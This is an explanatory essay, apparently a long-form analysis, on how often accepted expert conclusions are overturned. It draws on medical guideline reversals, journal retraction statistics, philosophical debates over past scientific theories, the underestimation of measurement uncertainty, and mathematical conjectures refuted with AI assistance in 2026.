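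Official guidelines come closer to stating a consensus than individual trials do. Mark Neuman of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tracked 619 "class I" recommendations, which say doctors should use a treatment or procedure, from 11 US heart guidelines published between 1998 and 2007 into each guideline's next version. According to Medical Xpress' *Study examines variation in cardiology practice guidelines over time* (2014), the panels kept 80.0 percent, downgraded 8.9 percent, omitted 10.8 percent and reversed 0.3 percent.

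The failure rate is 0.3 percent if we count only direct reversals, 9.2 percent if we add downgrades and 20 percent if we also add omissions. The last figure is hard to interpret because a panel may omit a recommendation it still supports if the advice has become too obvious to repeat or belongs in another document.

Recommendations with better evidence lasted longer. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014) reports that panels kept 90.5 percent of recommendations based on several randomised studies, 81 percent of those based on one trial or observational data, and 73.7 percent of those based on opinion. For a treatment that several trials support, these figures are a better starting point than the 40 percent from the reversal studies. Retention varied even more between guidelines, from 15.4 to 94.1 percent, so an average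 for cardiology can mislead about any one topic.

A retained recommendation may still be wrong, because the panel may have had no new evidence to consider. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, a review of 76 European and US heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024, found that only 14.1 percent of about 10,900 recommendations had the highest level of evidence, while 46 percent relied on expert opinion. Much of this advice has therefore never been tested in the kind of trial that could reverse it.

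Direct reversals are also rare in the treatment of digestive diseases. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared successive guidelines on 129 topics from 1990 to 2019 and found 11 reversals, spread over 10 topics (8 percent). It counted a reversal only when a society advised against something it had once recommended without making a new recommendation in its place, so replacing a failed drug with a better one would not count. Each topic can include dozens of recommendations, so the rate per recommendation must be far below 8 percent.

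### One drug from adoption to abandonment

Two of those 11 reversals concern pentoxifylline, a drug doctors gave to patients with severe alcoholic hepatitis, which is liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking. The case for it began with one randomised trial, in which fewer patients died on the drug than on a placebo. In 2010 the American College of Gastroenterology cited that trial when it suggested doctors consider pentoxifylline for severe disease.

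Two years later the European Association for the Study of the Liver went further and recommended the drug as the first treatment for patients with severe disease who also had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It cited the original trial and two others. In all three, the drug had reduced the number of patients who developed hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure that can follow liver disease.

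Later trials tested pentoxifylline against a placebo, against steroids, in combination with steroids, and in patients whom steroids had not helped. It did not improve short-term survival in any of them. In 2018 both societies withdrew their support. The American society cited nine trials and two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. One meta-analysis, of 10 studies, found no survival benefit. The other, of 22 studies, found a short-term benefit, but only low-quality evidence supported it.

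According to the table of evidence that Gholami and colleagues compiled, the European association cited the same trial in favor of the drug in 2012, because it had prevented kidney failure, and against it in 2018, because patients on the drug had not lived longer than those on a placebo. The reversal therefore came partly from giving more weight to survival, and only partly from new results.

Pentoxifylline kept its official support for six to eight years. Anyone who checked the American guideline's references in 2010 could have seen that the advice rested on a single trial. The advice had the standing of a consensus, but the evidence for it was little stronger than a single published finding, and a sensible estimate of its chance of failing would have taken that into account. A critic who rejected the advice in 2010 would have been right, but not because liver specialists tend to be wrong.

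### The half-life of medical knowledge

Some researchers measure how long claims last by their half-life, the time it takes for half of them to fall out of use. This can easily exaggerate how often claims prove false, because claims also fall out of use for other reasons. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England's health service. Half of them had been updated or withdrawn within 739 days, and half of those about drugs within 335 days. But an update could be a new web link or a clearer sentence, and even a "major" change could leave the advice as it was. The figures therefore reflect all the edits NICE made to its guidance during the pandemic, which were much more common than admissions of error.

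The best-known half-life for medical conclusions comes from *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues, 2002), which collected the main conclusions of 474 articles on hepatitis and cirrhosis from 1945 to 1999. Six liver specialists, who did not know where or when each conclusion had been published, judged whether it was still true, obsolete or false. In 2000, they considered 285 (60 percent) still true. The half-life was 45 years. Clough cited the result in a journal editorial, *Keeping up with medical ‘truth’*, as a reason for doctors to keep studying throughout their careers.

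*Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010), an updated version of the study, separates false conclusions from obsolete ones. In 2009, the specialists considered 284 conclusions true, 90 obsolete and 100 false. An obsolete conclusion may have been correct about a test or treatment that doctors no longer use. The half-life counts both obsolete and false conclusions as failures, but only 21 percent of the conclusions were false after 10 to 64 years.

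The update also allows a rough check of the half-life. If conclusions were overturned at a steady rate with a half-life of 45 years, about 37 of the 285 judged true should have been overturned between 2000 and 2009. The panel overturned only three, and reinstated two it had earlier rejected. It may have been slow to change its verdicts, since it started from its earlier ones and needed three of the five specialists to agree to a change. But the original half-life may also reflect the weak methods of older research more than the current rate of error. The sample included no randomised trials from before 1945 and only 30 from 1945 to 1964, compared with 80 from 1980 to 1999.

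## What do retractions reveal about error?

Journals have retracted about 12 of every 10,000 papers published between 2000 and 2024. Replication projects find failure rates hundreds of times higher. Journals retract papers mainly for misconduct and leave most failed findings in print, so the retraction rate is a poor guide to how often published findings are wrong. Retractions are more useful for testing how much a medical conclusion depends on individual papers, because researchers can remove the retracted trials from a review and recalculate the result.

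### How a journal retracts a paper

A retraction can start when a reader, an author or a university reports a problem to the journal. The editor investigates and can correct a limited mistake, publish an expression of concern to warn readers about serious doubts the journal has not yet resolved, or retract the paper if readers should not rely on it. A retracted paper normally stays online with a notice attached.

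Most large publishers belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which issues guidelines on when to retract papers. COPE (2020) advised editors to consider retraction when they had clear evidence that major error or fabrication had made the findings unreliable. It also listed grounds that do not make a result false, including plagiarism, publishing the same findings twice and copyright infringement.

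COPE revised its retraction guidelines in August 2025, largely because of paper mills, businesses that produce fake manuscripts and sell authorship. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors should no longer let a slow university investigation delay a retraction. When a journal retracts a large batch of papers, COPE also recommends a fresh review for authors who may have had no part in the fraud.

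Authors seldom ask for a retraction themselves. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,330 retracted randomised trials. Journals had initiated 85 percent of the retractions and authors 9 percent. Half of the trials had been in print for more than 21 months before retraction, and a quarter for more than seven years. In medicine more broadly, *Retractions in Rheumatology* (Vettori and Iudici, 2026) found a median delay of 17 months across about 15,000 retracted articles. These figures leave out flawed papers not yet retracted, so the full delays are probably longer.

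### How many papers, and why

The overall rate comes from Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, who found more than 49,000 retracted articles among nearly 42 million in Web of Science, a large index of journals. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, compared publishers over a similar period. Their rates differ enormously from one group of papers to another:

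| Group of papers | Retractions per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All fields, published 2000–2024 | 11.8 |
| All fields, published in 2022 | 42.6 |
| Physics | 3.5 |
| Electrical engineering and computer science | 34.0 |
| Elsevier | 4.0 |
| Hindawi | 320.0 |

Oppenlaender points out that a publisher's retraction record depends on its willingness and capacity to act as well as on how much misconduct there is. Hindawi's retraction rate is 80 times Elsevier's, but its findings are not necessarily 80 times as likely to be false. Its new owner, Wiley, withdrew about 11,000 Hindawi papers in a clean-up that peaked around 2023. ACM, a computing society that publishes journals and conference papers, has 354 retractions, and 98 percent of them relate to a single incident.

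Mass retractions can also dominate a small field's retraction rate. Zhou and colleagues put the rate for research on AI-enhanced learning at almost 297 times the average, which is about 35 percent of its papers. That figure mostly reflects where fraudulent papers clustered and where publishers looked for them.

The retraction rate has risen for decades. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 107 million works published from 1992 to 2021 and found that the share later retracted doubled about every 5.6 years, reaching 12 per 10,000 for papers from 2021. Zhou and colleagues counted a peak of over 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, followed by a fall to over 10,000 in 2024 and over 9,000 in 2025.

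A rising retraction rate could mean more bad papers or better detection, and the counts do not show which. Retraction Watch, a news site that also compiles the main retraction database, told a US congressional subcommittee in April 2026 that the growth was "a sign of progress", but added that journals still retract too slowly and too seldom. Germany's rate fell over the three decades and China's doubled every 3.5 years, but those trends may also reflect changes in both conduct and scrutiny.

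Honest mistakes account for a small share of retractions. Among the medical retractions that Vettori and Iudici could classify, 77.5 percent involved misconduct, 13.1 percent involved errors in data or figures without misconduct, and 9.4 percent had other causes. Their broad definition of misconduct includes authorship disputes and missing patient consent. They found fabricated data in 3,557 of the 15,308 articles, or 23 percent, and fake or doubtful peer review in 30 percent. Some articles had both problems.

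Mass-produced fraud now accounts for a large share of retractions. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), an analysis by the publisher MDPI, assigned each retraction from 2025 to its most serious cause. Paper mills and compromised peer review accounted for 43 percent, abuse of citations for 23 percent, and manipulated images or data for 15 percent. A single mass retraction can shift such percentages considerably. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* attributed 87.3 percent of retractions to misconduct, but only 66.9 percent after excluding Hindawi's mass retraction of 2023.

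### Why the retraction rate is not an error rate

About half of the social science papers that SCORE tested failed to replicate, a share more than 400 times the overall retraction rate of 0.12 percent. If only 25 percent of the claims were false, the lower of the two estimates worked out earlier, that share would still be about 200 times the retraction rate. In the fruit fly project, later evidence contradicted at least 6.9 percent of the claims, nearly 60 times the retraction rate. These comparisons are rough because the projects covered particular fields and the fruit fly team counted individual claims, with several per paper, but no plausible adjustment would close gaps this large.

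*Retraction data are still useless* (2026), an essay from the University of Regensburg, also contrasts the retraction rate, around 0.2 percent, with the share of published work that is unreliable, which it puts at 40 to over 80 percent. The upper end of that range seems too high for the literature as a whole, since many failed replications may have missed real effects. But the essay's main point, that nearly all unreliable papers carry no warning, holds even at much lower figures.

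Most findings that turn out to be wrong give an editor no reason to retract the paper. A careful team can get a false positive by chance, and when a larger study finds no effect, the first paper is still an accurate record of what the team did and saw. Researchers expect the later study to correct it. Some papers stay unretracted even when the case against them is stronger. Treves, Chinn and Krofel (2026) use the term "vampire articles" for flawed papers that escape retraction despite repeated evidence that nobody can reproduce their findings.

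Journals don't retract most suspected fraud either. A 2025 study found that they had retracted only 28.7 percent of suspected paper-mill products and 34.1 percent of papers with suspected image duplication, according to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’*. If every retraction so far had concerned a paper mill, and journals went on to retract the remaining suspected papers, the overall rate would rise from 12 to about 41 per 10,000, or 0.4 percent. Undetected fraud would add to this, but ordinary error, which rarely leads to retraction, probably accounts for most of the gap.

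The retraction rate also includes papers whose conclusions were true. If a team publishes the same sound trial in two journals, one journal may retract its copy while the other stands. Vettori and Iudici found duplication in 3,138 of the medical retractions and missing or withdrawn patient consent in 2,233. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* notes that some retractions result from a publisher's mistake. Oppenlaender's data include 98 reinstatements. Even invented data can support a true claim, since someone who fabricates data has good reason to report what experts already expect. None of these analyses tested whether the retracted claims were true, so the share that were is unknown.

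A retraction for fabrication removes a piece of evidence but doesn't provide evidence for the opposite claim. In the first section's example, a new study raised the probability that an accepted claim was wrong from 4 to 20 percent. If the team were found to have invented the data, the probability would return to 4 percent. Likewise, when a journal retracts a study that supported the consensus, the consensus loses that study's support, but a rival claim gains nothing beyond that. If the retracted paper was a duplicate, the original still counts, and the only mistake was to count it twice.

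### What happens to medical conclusions without the retracted trials

VITALITY, a study by Xu and colleagues, measured how much retracted trials had supported the results of meta-analyses. The team searched for every systematic review that had included data from any of the 1,330 trials in a meta-analysis, and found 847 reviews containing 4,095 meta-analyses. It exactly reproduced the published results of 3,902 of these, then removed the retracted trials and repeated the calculations with the same methods.

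| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changes direction | 8.4% |
| The result gains or loses statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changes by more than half | 15.7% |

The percentages are adjusted because many meta-analyses shared a trial or came from the same review. They apply only to meta-analyses that had included a retracted trial, so they do not mean that 8.4 percent of all medical meta-analyses point the wrong way.

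A change in significance is also weak evidence that the original conclusion was false. Removing any trial, even a sound one, leaves less data, and a result just under the 5 percent threshold can then rise above it. The team would have had to remove comparable sound trials as well to separate this effect from that of bad data, but the study was not designed to do this.

Xu and colleagues compared trials retracted for data problems with trials retracted for other reasons, but the comparison cannot settle whether much of the change came simply from losing data. They reported almost the same rates of change for both groups, which would suggest that it did. However, the percentages and ranges printed for the second group are identical, to the decimal, to those for another subgroup, the meta-analyses of treatment benefits, so one set may be a copying error.

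The 3.9 percent row probably contains few reversals, although it looks closest to a count of them. It represents 218 meta-analyses. Xu and colleagues treated a meta-analysis that lost all its trials as a special case of change in both direction and significance, and 205 of the original 4,095 fell into that category. Most of the 218 therefore probably lost all their evidence, which left the question open, and far fewer moved to the opposite answer.

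### From distorted reviews to guidelines

The 218 most affected meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, and the team found 157 guideline documents that had drawn on those reviews. But a guideline can cite a review without depending on the result that changed. A 2006 review compared droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for preventing nausea after surgery. Across all 19 trials, patients on droperidol had a 36 percent higher risk of nausea than those on granisetron. Only three trials remained after the retractions, and they showed no clear difference. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery cited the review but did not use this result.

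In another case, a retraction came closer to affecting medical advice. A 2019 Canadian guideline stated that aromatase inhibitors, a class of fertility drugs, were no better than the older drug clomiphene for unexplained infertility. It drew on a review in which four trials showed no clear difference in the number of dominant follicles, the egg sacs most likely to release an egg. Without the one trial that was retracted, the other three showed slightly more follicles with the aromatase inhibitor letrozole. More follicles need not mean more pregnancies, so the recommendation may still be right, but part of the evidence for it had changed.

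Xu and colleagues estimate that a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, counting only the 312 trials that entered any meta-analysis in the study. The other 1,018, about three-quarters of the total, entered none. Averaged over all 1,330 trials, the 847 reviews come to about 0.6 per trial. The team may have missed some reviews and guidelines, especially those not in English, so the real numbers could be higher.

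Many reviewers could have avoided the problem, since 38 percent of the 847 reviews appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* reports that Cochrane, a leading producer of systematic reviews, has since begun flagging reviews that rely on retracted papers and has found scores of such papers.

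### How far a consensus depends on single papers

About four in five of the meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance without the retracted trials. The typical meta-analysis had included one retracted trial, and in half of them retracted trials made up no more than a sixth of the total. The odds that the effect would change direction were 2.6 times as high for a meta-analysis of ten studies as for one of 20 or more. Discrediting one trial therefore usually does little to weaken a conclusion that rests on dozens, but it may remove all the support for a conclusion that rests on a single trial, as the advice to use pentoxifylline did in 2010.

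The number of trials behind a conclusion is not enough to judge its reliability, because several can prove unreliable at once. The 2006 review also pooled eight trials on whether droperidol causes dizziness, and journals later retracted all eight. One dishonest team can supply many papers, so anyone estimating how likely such a conclusion is to be overturned needs to know how many separate teams produced the trials.

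## Does the history of science show that most accepted theories fall?

Even separate teams of researchers can share a mistaken theory. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely agreed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and their experiments seemed to confirm it. Philosophers have cited such cases to argue that most of today's accepted theories will be overturned too. The historical record does not establish that the rate is that high, or that it is low, because the people who tried to estimate it used either examples chosen to make a point or reference works that favour surviving ideas.

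### Laudan's list

The best-known version of the pessimistic induction comes from *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), by the American philosopher Larry Laudan. He attacked scientific realism, the view that a theory which explains and predicts well is probably close to the truth and that the things it describes exist. Laudan listed 12 theories that were once successful although, as far as we can now tell, their central objects do not exist. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston (a substance that burning materials supposedly released), caloric (a fluid that supposedly carried heat) and two kinds of aether.

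Some of these theories had passed demanding tests. The aether theory of light implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of a disc's shadow, a startling prediction that proved correct.

Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose objects we still think exist, one could find half a dozen successful theories whose objects we now reject. That would put the failure rate at six in seven. But in the same paper he wrote that a proper test would require "extensive sifting of the historical record", which he did not attempt. A count would also need rules for what qualifies as a single theory. Laudan listed the optical and electromagnetic aethers separately, for example, but someone else could fairly treat them as one.

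Philosophers still disagree about what Laudan's list was meant to prove, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. Many read it as an argument from how often past theories failed, which is the only reading that offers a base rate. Others think Laudan wanted only to show that a successful theory need not be true, and a few good counterexamples might be enough for that, however rare they were.

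Peter Lewis objected in 2001 that even a long list of successful theories that turned out to be false does not show that success is poor evidence of truth. Suppose that 1 theory in 50 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5 percent of false theories also succeed. Among 1,000 theories, all 20 true ones succeed, and so do 49 of the 980 false ones. About 71 percent of the successful theories are false, even though success is 20 times as common among true theories as among false ones.

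Lewis's point preserves success as a test of truth, but most of the successful theories in this example are still false. If the test were stricter, so that only 0.5 percent of false theories could pass it, about five would succeed alongside the 20 true ones, and 80 percent of the successful theories would be true. The case for trusting current theories more than the past theories Laudan listed therefore depends largely on whether current theories have passed harder tests.

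The answer also depends on whether a theory that survives in part counts as a failure. Physicists still use Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects, but they no longer explain them with an aether. Newton's law of gravity survives as an approximation within Einstein's theory. Realists such as Stathis Psillos argue that scientists usually kept the parts that made old theories successful. The philosopher Kyle Stanford replies that realists pick out those parts with hindsight. He argues that they use current theory to decide both what an old theory got right and what made it succeed, so the two are bound to match.

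Psillos answers that scientists can often independently identify the source of an old theory's success. Einstein, for instance, accepted that Newton's theory already explained most of the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, and he set out to recover Newton's law as a special case. He refined Newton's law as a way to calculate orbits but overturned it as an account of what gravity is. Anyone counting reversals has to decide which of these claims to track.

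### Why accepted theories fell

Scientists today have more data and better instruments than their predecessors, and they have eliminated more wrong hypotheses. But Frost-Arnold points out in *How to be a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist* that scientists in 1850 could have said the same about those of 1720. Whether past failures are a guide to the present depends on what caused them and whether that cause still operates.

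In 2006, Kyle Stanford proposed a reason that accepted theories fall, which he called the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out the alternatives, but this works only if they have considered all the serious ones. Stanford argued that scientists had often not yet thought of other serious theories that fitted the evidence equally well. Human psychology cannot have changed much in a few centuries, so today's scientists are probably overlooking some alternatives too.

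Some theories are probably more likely to be overturned than others. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the risk depends on how the scientific community is organised and how much time has passed since the theory appeared. If thousands of researchers have had good reason over a century to look for a rival and have found none, that is some evidence that no good rival exists. A theory that one small group proposed last year does not yet have this evidence in its favour.

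Another cause, Frost-Arnold adds, is that the evidence available at the time can be misleading. Ancient astronomers considered the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun. If it did, the nearer stars should have appeared to shift position during the year, but nobody could see a shift. The shift is real but tiny, and astronomers did not detect it until 1838.

Better instruments can even lead scientists to worse conclusions. In the 1740s John Needham boiled gravy in sealed containers, looked at it under a microscope and saw particles that seemed to be alive. He concluded that life could arise from non-living matter. Lazzaro Spallanzani repeated the experiment, saw nothing alive and correctly rejected the conclusion. But Needham had the better microscope, which could show bacteria jiggling at random in the liquid, while Spallanzani's was too weak to show them.

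Whether a dissenter was right depends partly on why the accepted theory failed. If the theory that replaced it had not yet been conceived, every rival available at the time was also wrong. If misleading evidence had led scientists to accept it, a rival they rejected may have been correct. For example, the chemist John Dalton thought a water molecule had one hydrogen atom and one oxygen atom. Amedeo Avogadro soon proposed the correct formula, H₂O, but most chemists rejected his ideas for about half a century. Frost-Arnold thinks both causes are probably needed to explain the historical record, but gives examples rather than a count of how often each applied.

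### Attempts to count

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried to replace Laudan's hand-picked list with random samples. For a 2013 paper, he collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from various sources and drew 40 at random. He judged that 72 percent of these theories were accepted, 15 percent abandoned and 12 percent debated.

In a later study, *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched a chemistry dictionary, a physics dictionary and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". From the 1,046 entries he found, he again drew 40 at random. He classed 32 as accepted, 3 as abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and 5 as debated (preons, supermembranes, jumping genes, the multiverse and superstrings). He concluded that the "graveyard" of theories may be a philosophers' myth.

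Even in a perfectly random sample of 40, finding 3 abandoned items is compatible with a true abandonment rate of about 2 to 20 percent.

A more serious problem is that most of the 40 items are not theories. The accepted ones include atoms, enzymes, electric potential and oxidation, which are objects, quantities and processes. A word can stay in use after scientists reject the theory behind it. Dalton's atomic theory and Niels Bohr's theory of the atom both appear on a list of false but successful theories that the philosopher Timothy Lyons compiled in 2002. Atoms exist, but both theories were wrong about them, so Lyons can correctly count two failures where Mizrahi correctly counts "atom" as a survivor.

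The items are not independent either. Five of the 32 are ions, counterions, ion pairs, radical ions and the ion atmosphere, and all five would be overturned if ions turned out not to exist. The sample therefore contains less information than 32 independent items would.

Some of the verdicts are also doubtful. Biologists now accept, in broad outline, epigenesis, the view that an embryo forms its parts gradually rather than enlarging a miniature body present from the start. They also accept jumping genes, stretches of DNA that can move within a genome. The multiverse is classed as debated in this sample, but Mizrahi lists it as current in another. With only three abandoned items in total, changing one verdict would change the rate a lot.

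The choice of sources probably distorts the result most. Dictionaries of chemistry and physics exist mainly to explain terms that readers still meet. Mizrahi notes that these dictionaries have entries on discarded ideas and that the historical companion reaches back to the Renaissance. But an abandoned idea usually needs to be famous to get an entry. Suppose scientists abandoned 250 of 500 past ideas, and a dictionary includes 90 percent of the survivors but only 10 percent of the rest. It would have 225 entries on survivors and 25 on abandoned ideas. A random sample of its entries would suggest a failure rate of about 10 percent, when the true rate was 50 percent.

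Mizrahi also searched scientific journals for forms of the word "posit" and examined 50 results each from the life sciences and physics. He found 32 current ideas in the life sciences and 42 in physics, and pointed out that Laudan had listed only 12 abandoned ones. This comparison does not show how often theories fail, because examining 500 results instead of 100 would have produced a longer list of current ideas whatever the failure rate. The articles date from the early 1980s to 2016, so most of the scientists who wrote them presumably still believed in the ideas they were discussing.

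Someone could avoid most of these problems by drawing a random sample of the theories that textbooks from, say, 1880 present as settled, and checking what happened to each one. Researchers have done something similar with heart guidelines and medical trial results, but neither Laudan nor Mizrahi did it for scientific theories. Mizrahi's samples count against Laudan's guess of six failed theories for every one that lasted, because they show how easy it is to list ideas that have lasted, but they cannot show how many theories have fallen.

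### Old failures and recent science

Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that Laudan's examples come from an unrepresentative period. The numbers of scientists and published papers have doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries, so about half of all scientific work dates from the last 15 to 20 years. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, during about the first 5 percent of all scientific work to date. Fahrbach added that most theories from the last 50 to 80 years are still accepted.

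Recent theories have also had less time to fall. Suppose the number of theories doubles every 20 years and half of all theories fall within a century of being proposed. Most theories would then be young, and only about 17 percent of those ever proposed would have fallen so far, although nearly all would fall eventually. Mizrahi found a similar share, 15 percent, in 2013. A low share of abandoned theories so far therefore does not rule out that nearly all current theories will eventually fall.

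Brad Wray made a related objection in 2013. Someone in 1950 could have dismissed the failures from before 1890 as unrepresentative because most scientific work had been done since then, and someone in 1890 could have said the same about failures from before 1830. In Wray's view, later changes proved both wrong. When output doubles every 20 years, about 88 percent of all work is always less than 60 years old, so the fact that most work is recent doesn't by itself show that the present is special.

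The volume of research is also a poor measure of how well scientists have tested a theory. Florian Müller argued in 2015 that a field usually establishes its basic results quickly, while later progress takes much more work. A tenfold increase in papers may therefore produce much less than a tenfold increase in evidence.

Fahrbach's strongest point is about theories old enough to have failed by now. In the invented example above, 29 to 43 percent of theories from 50 to 80 years ago should have fallen. Fahrbach wrote that his opponents would struggle to find "even one or two convincing examples" from that period. But there are some candidates. Laudan pointed out that until the 1960s, geologists had a successful science that assumed continents do not move sideways. Astronomers abandoned steady-state cosmology, in which the universe has no beginning, at about the same time. Fahrbach could reply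 that neither theory was as successful as today's best theories. That may be true, but a critic could fairly ask him to set the standard for success before looking at which theories survived.

Fahrbach's later paper, *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, relies less on the number of papers. He restricts his claim to the best current theories, such as the atomic theory of matter, evolution and the germ theory of disease, and argues that they have made far more correct predictions, and far better ones, than any theory that scientists later rejected. If so, they have passed the kind of stricter test that changed the result in Lewis's example. This is a good reason to think such theories are much less likely to fail than Laudan's list suggests. The argument does not cover every position that experts present as settled, because many have far less support than the germ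 theory.

In a 2022 book on what he calls future-proof science, Peter Vickers proposed a way to identify lasting claims without judging the evidence directly. He argued that a claim will last if at least 95 percent of the relevant scientists are willing to state it as fact without hedging, and if their community is large, international and diverse. These criteria apply to specific claims, such as that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy, so a claim can meet them even if the broader theory around it later changes. But scientific communities of this kind are mostly recent, so claims that meet the criteria have had fairly little time to fail.

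### When later measurements miss the stated range

Physical constants allow a more exact test than theories do, because scientists publish both a value and an estimate of how far off it might be. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined past values and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, with an uncertainty of 4. The accepted value is now about 299,792, so Birge's error was about four times his stated uncertainty.

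In 2017 the physicist David Bailey published a much larger study, covering 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. If errors followed the usual bell curve and researchers judged them correctly, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found that disagreements this large were up to 100,000 times more common, or as many as about one comparison in 17. He also found that medical researchers generally judged their uncertainties about as well as physicists did.

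These studies show that physicists understated their uncertainty about the constants, not that their values were badly wrong. Birge's value was off by less than 0.01 percent, and later work refined it, but he underestimated how wrong he might be. Because experts can be very accurate and still too confident, someone who uses a published uncertainty to judge a dissenting measurement should allow for larger errors than the published range allows, especially when the dissenting value lies just outside that range.

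### Proof and expectation in mathematics

Mathematicians can distinguish more clearly than other researchers between what they have established and what they merely expect. A correct proof settles a statement permanently, and a statement that nobody has proved or disproved remains a conjecture, however confident people are about it. Gowers (2023) observes that mathematicians still judge how probable conjectures are, using phrases such as "almost certainly", and might accept bets on them if pressed.

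This confidence can come close to a scientific consensus. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Scott Aaronson remarked that in other sciences people would by now have declared it a law of nature, and Barak (2012) tended to agree in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*. P versus NP remains open, but in 2026 AI systems helped refute two other well-known conjectures.

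The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if that determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample discovered with the AI model Fable had disproved the conjecture in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify.

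Computer scientists had relied more heavily on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which can be described using *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for up to three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but the time still grew exponentially. Under ETH, no method could avoid exponential growth, and for some fixed number *c* greater than zero, every method would need at least about 2 to the power *cn* steps in the worst case.

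In October 2026 an OpenAI model found a method that breaks this limit, and the company verified the result with Lean, a program that checks proofs. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). Because √log *n* keeps growing, the exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of *n*, which ETH had ruled out. But √log *n* grows so slowly that doubling it requires raising *n* to its fourth power.

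The result therefore has no direct practical use. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of OpenAI's two versions tries every possibility whenever a problem has fewer than 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses (the rules in the switch puzzle). The observable universe contains only about 2 to the power 266 atoms. ETH is false as a statement about all possible inputs, but the new method makes no problem that fits in a computer easier to solve.

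The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) did not overturn any accepted proof. Researchers had proved many results of the form "if ETH is true, then this problem cannot be solved quickly". Those proofs are still correct, but they no longer show that the problems are hard, because ETH is false. Anyone who had quoted only the conclusion of such a theorem would have presented a shared expectation as a fact.

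Experts had not all been equally sure of ETH. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist now at MIT, published his personal probabilities for open problems in a 2019 volume. 脊戸, in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a Japanese introduction to the subject, reproduces them. They include estimates for two stronger versions of ETH:

| Conjecture | Williams's probability that it is true | Status in December 2026 |
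|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 80% | Open |
| ETH | 70% | False |
| Strong ETH (with longer rules, no method does much better than trying all 2ⁿ settings) | 25% | False |
| Nondeterministic strong ETH (even checking a proof that no setting works can take nearly that long) | 15% | False |

Williams's estimates were good for the two stronger versions but worse for ETH itself, where his Brier score is 0.49. But OpenAI's algorithm refuted all three at once, so this is closer to one test of his judgement than to three. According to a quotation on Stack Exchange (2019), he also warned that his numbers were "nothing too rigorous" and that the comparison between problems mattered more than the numbers themselves.

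If ETH were true, P ≠ NP would be too, so the 20 percent that he gave to P = NP must lie within the 30 percent that he gave to ETH being false. Taken literally, his estimates imply that once we learn ETH is false, the probability of P = NP should rise from 20 percent to 20 divided by 30, or 67 percent. That is probably too high, because the new method only just breaks ETH, while P = NP would require an enormously faster one. Still, people who relied on both conjectures should now be somewhat less confident in P ≠ NP.

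Some of Williams's colleagues thought he was too doubtful. The blog Computational Complexity (2018) called his 20 percent estimate for P = NP "nearly 20% too high" and noted that the field had seen no surprises on that scale since the early 1990s. When OpenAI had its result, it asked Williams to lead the outside experts who would study and release it, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, according to the Chinese science newspaper report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026).

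A leading expert had publicly given ETH a 30 percent chance of being false, even though researchers had built on it for nearly 30 years and an outsider could easily have taken it for settled knowledge. Experts may adopt an assumption just to find out what would follow from it, so how often they rely on it can be a poor guide to how strongly they believe it.

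## How often do news reports prove wrong, and how often are they corrected?

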